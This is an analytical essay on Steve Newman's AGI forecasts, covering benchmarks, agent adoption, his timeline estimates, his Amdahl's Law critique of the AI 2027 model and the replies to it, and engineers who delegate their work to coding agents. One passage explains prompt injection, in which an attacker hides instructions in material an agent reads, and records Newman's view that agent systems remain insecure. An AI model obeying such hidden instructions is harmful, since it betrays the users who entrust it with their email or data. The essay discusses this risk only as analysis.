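Mathematics is the easiest to score, because proving the local smoothing conjecture was clearly a major step beyond o3. Everyday tasks are harder to score. In a footnote, Newman quoted a joke by Jack Morris that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis before it could reliably plan him a weekend in Boston. Nobody publishes a score for planning such a trip, so Simonelli's question remains unanswered.

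The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in "Remote Labor Index" (October 2025), comes closer to measuring messy work. It tests agents on real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such a rise in 13 months does not fit the slow path, on which AI improves only where answers are black and white. But a freelance client has usually written a brief and gathered the files. Newman's example was harder, because to draft a company's next marketing campaign, an AI would have to search internal sources for the brand guidelines, the target audience and the results of past campaigns.

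Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, according to "Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy" (CNA, October 2026). Programmers go further and trust agents with real work. In April 2026, Newman told Cognitive Revolution that, from what he heard, one person running a suite of agents now did work that used to take a whole team.

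Newman's standard was that agents should resist trickery well enough that it doesn't hold back adoption. In the same interview, he said that each new model seemed less vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Yet everyone agreed, he said, that the whole system was "totally insecure and broken if you trust it with anything". Partly for that reason, he had not let an agent answer his own email. He compared himself to the man in *Raiders of the Lost Ark* who sees the snakes and tells his friend to go first. Millions of people have since taken the risk. Trickery has not stopped adoption, but that may be more because people accept the risk than because agents have gained the robustness Newman expected from better reasoning.

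Spending is the clearest sign. "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree" (Fortune, October 2026) puts the combined 2026 plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $740 billion. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to "Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%..." (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Newman took such growth as a sign of the companies' confidence as well as their resources.

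The sign about larger models fits awkwardly with the rest of the list because progress on the fast path does not depend on them, so its absence would not count for much. Breakthroughs matter more and are harder to judge. Robust work over many hours was one of three abilities that Newman hoped a new technique would bring. AI can now do this in software, but note-keeping and heavier training seem to have contributed more than any single invention like o1. Newman allowed for this in a footnote, saying that steady improvement might cross an unnoticed threshold and look like a breakthrough. That is reasonable, but it means almost any jump in ability could count as a breakthrough.

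A LessWrong commenter raised a related objection at the time, that Newman's emphasis on breakthroughs might lead him to discount a change that could bring AGI much closer. The commenter saw about a 20% chance that by January 2027 AI would have automated most of a research engineer's job, making a company's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times faster. The commenter thought that scaling up existing methods could be enough to achieve this, and noted that putting a language model in an agent loop was not much of a breakthrough either. The rise in time horizons since then supports this objection.

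Another commenter expected slower progress. They argued that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, and that companies already use all their computing capacity, so AI short of AGI might double the pace of research at most. The same commenter saw close to no progress from GPT-3 to o1 in the skills an autonomous agent needs. A third correctly replied that METR had spent dozens of staff-years measuring autonomy and had found rapid improvement.

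By these scores, the two years since the essay look much more like the fast path than the slow one, but they don't meet Newman's test, which was that more or less every sign would appear by 2026. Most clearly, AI still can't step into a job as a new hire would.

### How AI spreads through the economy

Newman wanted to see AI step into a task and adapt, without employers having to arrange the work around it. The Remote Labor Index suggests AI can't yet do this reliably, since even the best agent did worse than a professional on more than half of the projects.

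In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he singled out inertia among the obstacles to adoption because it might mean that AI was still too inflexible to be worth the trouble. Adoption might lag until AI became radically superhuman, when people would have strong incentives to get around the obstacles.

By August 2025, he thought that the change could come suddenly within a workplace, and he compared it to a phase change in physics. As long as people coordinate the work, it matters little that AI is fast and can run around the clock. Once AI does most of the higher-level work, a manager might arrive each morning to find two weeks of progress to catch up on, and would soon be little more than a spectator.

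In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he applied the same idea to the public. A virus dies out if each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, but spreads through the population if the number is 1.1. ChatGPT similarly took off when someone happened to present existing capabilities in a way that caught people's attention. Newman himself joined a wave of people who took up Claude Code in December 2025. A new model had come out, but he also had time off and had read that it was worth trying.

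The host, Nathan Labenz, quoted a passage in which Newman had called AI's impact the product of eight factors. Several are technical, such as training and the computing power used to answer a question, while others concern people, such as users' skill and the redesign of workflows. If all eight improved by 20%, the impact would grow more than fourfold. But because the factors multiply, one close to zero keeps the impact small, however good the others are. Models can therefore improve quickly without changing much in a workplace that has not reorganised to use them.

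Newman thought it plausible, perhaps probable, that even with faster adoption of AI, cheaper programming would create enough demand for software to keep the number of programming jobs from falling, at least until AI is better at everything.

### The dates he has given

Newman seldom attaches a year to his predictions. In his 2023 exchange with Kokotajlo on LessWrong, he argued that AI was highly unlikely to be capable of replacing 99% of fully remote jobs within four years. In January 2025, he gave the end of 2028 as the earliest date he could easily imagine for AGI. He did not offer a most likely year. He wrote "I struggle to put a number on this" about the fast path, and his slow path includes no date for AGI.

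In August 2025, he called some people's estimates unrealistically short, again without giving one of his own. Later that year, he calculated from METR's trend that software engineering would be fully automated between the early 2030s and 2035. This calculation covered only one profession and depended on the trend continuing. That November, he reported in *Hyperproductivity* (Newman, 2025) that some teams were using agents to "enter takeoff", and that their feats of productivity grew every week.

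By April 2026, he was less sure of his caution. He told Cognitive Revolution that the models were amazing and still far from AGI, but that "quite a ways might only be like five years now", which would mean 2031. He gave Mythos, an Anthropic model that had proved very good at finding security flaws, 300 points on a scale where human-level ability at everything would be about 50,000. He struggled to say which abilities the missing points stood for. His example was that AI could not take his place in a dinner conversation with his wife, but he called it silly and worried that his difficulty in finding better ones meant he was "full of it".

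He was also unsure how far superhuman coding and mathematics would carry over to marketing, teaching or managing a team, and whether robotics would take decades more. Waymo had convinced him that driverless cars work, but they took decades to develop, and driving is a simple case. A car can only speed up, slow down and turn left or right, which he said gives it about as many degrees of freedom as one finger, and it can pull over when it gets stuck. But he could not rule out that a superintelligent AI would solve robotics quickly. His dates depend heavily on this, because if capable robots are 30 years away, AI will not be able to do 95% of the economy's work by 2031, however good it becomes at desk work.

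Newman's figures of four years in 2023 and four in 2025 were minimums, while his 2026 figure of five years was how soon he thought a harder target might be reached. So although the figures have not fallen, he has moved towards shorter timelines, without committing to a central estimate. His 2023 prediction will be the first that can be checked, when its four years run out in 2027.

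## Whether AI will speed up its own development

Most forecasters who give much earlier dates for AGI than Newman expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. The most detailed version of that argument is the scenario AI 2027, which Newman examined in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* in April 2025, the month the scenario came out. He thought it was the best-researched case for short timelines and "a much better model than I could have constructed", but not strong evidence for any particular year. The scenario's authors were less certain than its title suggests, and one of them, Eli Lifland, gave only a 20% chance that events would move at least as fast as it describes.

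### The AI 2027 model

The model has five milestones on the way to ASI. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI. They then estimated the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research would go with AI. They mostly left out growth in computing power because they expected the later steps to happen too quickly for new chips to matter much.

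| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only time from the previous milestone | Progress multiplier once reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench saturated | Match the best human coders on a set of AI research tasks | Expected "some time in 2026" | 1.05–1.6 |
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and cheaper | 30–75 months | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 3.4 years | 25 |
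| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 19 years | 250 |
| ASI | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 95 years | 2,000 |

The last three gaps add up to more than 117 years of human work, but the multipliers reduce this to less than a year. The 19-year gap would take about nine months at 25 times the normal speed and less than one month at 250 times. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 as the work gets done. If it grows by the same percentage with each year's worth of work, the gap takes about three and a half months. The same calculation gives about two months for the 95-year gap and four months for the 3.4-year gap, which takes the longest even though it involves the least work.

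Newman's general complaint was that the model strings guesses together, so an error in one carries through to the end. His example is the 95-year gap. The forecasters guessed that going from outperforming one company's researchers to outperforming the whole field would take a bit less than the previous jump, and that extending this to every other cognitive task would take about half as much as that jump. One of them later explained to him that the unit was doublings of all the research effort so far. The final gap needs about one and a half times as many doublings as the one before, and each doubling takes as much work as everything that preceded it, which is how 19 years can become 95. Small changes to the guesses would move the answer by decades.

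### Amdahl's Law

His main objection was to the size of the multipliers. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor of *s*, Amdahl's Law gives the overall speedup as

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

However large *s* becomes, the result cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Commenting as snewman, he worked through an example with 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of AI research. Suppose AI becomes vastly superhuman at 150 of them and moderately superhuman at 40, but gives little help with the last ten. Those ten are at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster. For research to go 2,000 times faster, the work that AI doesn't speed up can be at most 0.05% of the total, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, even if everything else takes no time.

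Newman knew the problem from managing people. A few months earlier, a commenter had asked him to imagine nearly free junior staff who worked ten times faster and never stopped. He replied that assigning tasks and checking the results would overwhelm whoever was in charge, and that he had probably never led a team more than five times as productive as he was alone.

AI 2027 had anticipated the objection. It described an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but no help in carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, progress could more than double, because researchers would learn more from each experiment. Newman granted that strength in one skill could compensate somewhat for weakness in others, but he thought AI research had too many different parts for it to make up for weakness in all of them. He also expected AI to learn to run experiments long before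 it learned to choose good ones.

The commenter who imagined the free junior staff also found another way around the limit. Suppose researchers split their time equally between two lines of work, either of which could replace the other, and AI speeds up the first 30-fold but doesn't help with the second. By the formula, research goes slightly less than twice as fast. But if everyone moves to the first line, it could go more than ten times as fast. Newman called this a good point.

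I think these two replies do real damage to the simple version of his argument.

The formula assumes a fixed list of jobs that must all be done, but researchers can drop a line of work that goes slowly. Newman suspected this. The projects he had worked on had specifications to meet, and he said he had no experience of AI research, where a quick, rough attempt may be enough to show whether an idea is promising.

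His other three objections were shorter:

- Improving a model involves much more than experiments, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, and some of this will resist automation.
- The forecasts rest on benchmarks made of tidy tasks.
- Hofstadter's Law states that a project always takes longer than expected, even when one allows for Hofstadter's Law.

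### The replies and what he withdrew

The most damaging reply came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. He pointed out that each milestone is defined by the AI's weakest relevant skill. An AI that couldn't help with ten out of 200 activities would not yet count as a "superhuman AI researcher". Newman had taken the term to cover only what a person with that job title does. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to rival the best experts at basically everything except vision.

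Greenblatt added that these AIs would run about 30 times faster than people, so if they only matched humans on Newman's last 1% of the work, the limit on the speedup would be 3,000 times rather than 100. Newman answered that speed doesn't help where the output is too poor to use. Greenblatt replied that in that case the AI would not have reached the milestone.

In a follow-up post, Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's Law would hold back progress after each milestone. But broader milestones should take longer to reach, and developers have to reach each one without help from the system they are trying to build. Lifland gave a reason to expect the first steps to be even harder. He argued that month-long coding projects are as difficult to grade along the way as vaguer kinds of work, so AI would not master coding much before it mastered those. Newman took this to mean that a superhuman coder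 would have to be close to AGI.

The argument therefore moved, probably rightly, from how fast research goes after the milestones to how long the milestones take. By the rough sum above, getting from superhuman coder to ASI takes nine or ten months, and halving every multiplier would lengthen this to only 19 months. Newman could add most of a decade only if the multipliers were about ten times too high. Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, which Newman found "quite plausible".

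One of the AI 2027 authors conceded that forecasts like theirs might share the usual bias of plans described by Hofstadter's Law, that things take longer than expected. Another comment from the AI 2027 side gave evidence in the other direction. Its author's median date for AGI had moved from about 2060 to 2031 in three years, partly because benchmark scores kept beating expectations. Newman accepted that this counted against him. He replied that recent progress had also revealed how much was left to do, though he admitted he had no real evidence for this.

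He ended by asking how fast AI would improve at messy tasks and whether it could deliver such speedups with roughly fixed supplies of computing power, outside data and human experts.

### Research taste and computing power

The second question depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Greenblatt guessed that the median employee of an AI company gets about a tenth as much as the best one out of the same computing power. An AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would get 100 times as much as the best employee. He thought it reasonable to extrapolate that far because he saw no sign of the gains slowing within the human range.

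A reader of the follow-up suggested imagining the reverse, a company with OpenAI's computers but only 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly. The reader argued that this company would surely fall far behind, so much better and faster researchers should pull far ahead. Newman still suspected that other activities mattered besides thinking about algorithms, writing code and analysing data. The comparison shows that a shortage of talent can slow research down, but not that extra talent keeps helping at the same rate once the computers are always busy with good experiments.

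One commenter objected to Newman's expectation that taste would come late, and listed three ways an AI might acquire it: by observing far more experiments, by learning more from each one, or by reasoning at great length from weak taste. The commenter thought Newman expected the first, and suggested that AI might instead learn from a laboratory's existing research logs or from interviews with its researchers. The second way would require the sample-efficient learning that Newman thinks AI lacks.

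Few measurements were available in 2025. One of the AI 2027 authors guessed that AI was already making research about 1.1 times as fast. He cited a late-2024 survey of only four researchers, whose median estimate was that research was 1.15 times as fast as it would be without post-2022 AI. The model's multipliers of 25 and above were therefore based on extrapolation.

Some people in the industry are more confident than Newman that full automation is coming. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) called it a "reluctant view" that we are living in the time when AI research will be automated end to end. Newman had suggested a more careful test: list all the activities in AI research and see how many are getting faster, and by how much. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives part of such a record. Anthropic's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots,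 and later had agents write and edit whole files. This is a large change in programming, but Newman's test also needs figures for the other activities in AI research.

### Hyperproductivity

Newman can best judge a speedup for himself in programming. In November 2025, he described engineers who delegate their jobs to AI agents and spend their time improving the agents and their tools. He called this hyperproductivity.

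One of them, Jesse Vincent, built a tool called Superpowers on top of Anthropic's Claude Code. It makes the agent ask questions, propose a design in short sections, write a plan, and check its progress against the design every few steps. One of the first skills Vincent taught it was how to create new skills. To test a new skill, the tool picks a task the skill should help with, confirms that an agent fails without it, and checks whether the agent succeeds with it. Each new skill can help in making the next.

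A Microsoft team developing a toolkit called Amplifier uses it to study past sessions and find where a person had to guide the agent, so that nobody has to give the same guidance again. Liu Xiaopai, a programmer in Beijing, applies the same approach to the rest of a business. He had Claude generate 10,000 website names overnight and check which were available. He works mostly alone and reports more than $1 million a year in profit from one or two dozen products.

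Newman thought the early stages of an intelligence explosion might look like this, although people were still involved. Another difference from the AI 2027 story is that these engineers improve the instructions and tools around a model, but the model itself stays the same until a laboratory releases a new one. Their gains should therefore level off once better tools can get no more out of that model.

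He had recently argued that full automation of software engineering was years away, and now wrote that his confidence was "shaken, but not yet broken". As far as he knew, all these teams were working on small, new projects, while most developers maintain large, old ones. The biggest project the Amplifier team had reported was Amplifier itself. The teams also chose work that suited their tools, and he doubted that the agents could reliably handle complicated, unfamiliar problems. The team members may also have been exceptional people; Instagram had only 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

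Newman also did not expect the method to spread easily. Some teams were spending thousands of dollars a day on AI, and people often described the work as exhausting, because any routine they settled into was the next thing to automate. The productivity figures came from the teams themselves, which is another reason for caution. Even a real tenfold gain might not change much at first. Microsoft Office, for example, would not become ten times better if its engineers worked ten times faster. Newman expected the large effects to come when AI laboratories adopted the method. The few anecdotes he had heard suggested the laboratories had not yet done so.

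### Small programs and large systems

A few months later, in Second Thoughts' *Software Too Cheap to Meter*, he described one of his own very small projects, a page that Claude built for reviewing his spam folder. It groups similar messages, shows which of his addresses each one went to, and lets him rescue a real email with one click. It saves him about three minutes a week and took well under an hour of his time. No company would build a product to save one person so little time, but it was now worthwhile for him to do so. However, he wrote that agents could not create large, complex applications on their own. A reader doubted that AI-written code would help non-technical people as much, because users are often right about what annoys them but wrong about how to fix it.

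In the April 2026 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Newman considered how AI would have changed a much larger job. After SentinelOne bought Scalyr, his team had to replace the data storage and query engine beneath SentinelOne's main product while the company was preparing to go public. Nobody fully understood the old system, the few engineers who might have explained it were too busy, and the team struggled even to estimate the next year's cloud bill. Newman would have used agents to investigate, because they could have pursued a hundred questions at once and written a report on each, and a mistake would not have taken the service down. He would not have let them write the new production system without close supervision, though he wondered whether that would still be true in a year or two.

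This division fits most of the evidence in his essays. Agents are already very useful where a person can check or ignore the result, and less useful where an error has serious consequences. The division also affects what he would look for when hiring. He said decades of established good practice now count for less, so he would want people who are comfortable working without set methods. He guessed that communication would matter more too, because each engineer with a suite of agents has to do as much coordinating as a whole team. He compared the future of programming jobs to the switch from horses to cars, which he imagined had created more transport jobs than it destroyed, though very different ones. He suggested that the job of software engineer might give way to something like product manager.

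### What goes into a better model

In the same interview, he said it was getting harder to be confident that AI was not on the verge of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better one. He could imagine AI research being automated within a year, but he could also imagine some part of the work taking much longer, though he did not know which part.

His example was the design of training environments, the practice worlds in which models learn by trial and error. He wondered what someone who had been building them since the project that became o1 knows that a junior developer does not. It might be a subtle sense of which exercises will stretch a model. Deciding what to ask the thousands of human experts whom laboratories consult, or learning from users' complaints, might take a similar skill. AI may soon have these skills if they are much like coding, but otherwise they could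 be the slow 1% in his old example.

Newman had asked this question a year earlier, when he wanted someone to list everything that goes into a new model. Lifland had tried listing the tasks while working on AI 2027, but thought it less useful than reasoning at a higher level because he expected research taste to carry over from one kind of work to another. METR could not get a useful evaluation design from the models, which supports Newman on one item. Designing a good evaluation, like designing a good training environment, requires someone to decide what a model should be able to do and how to tell whether it can.
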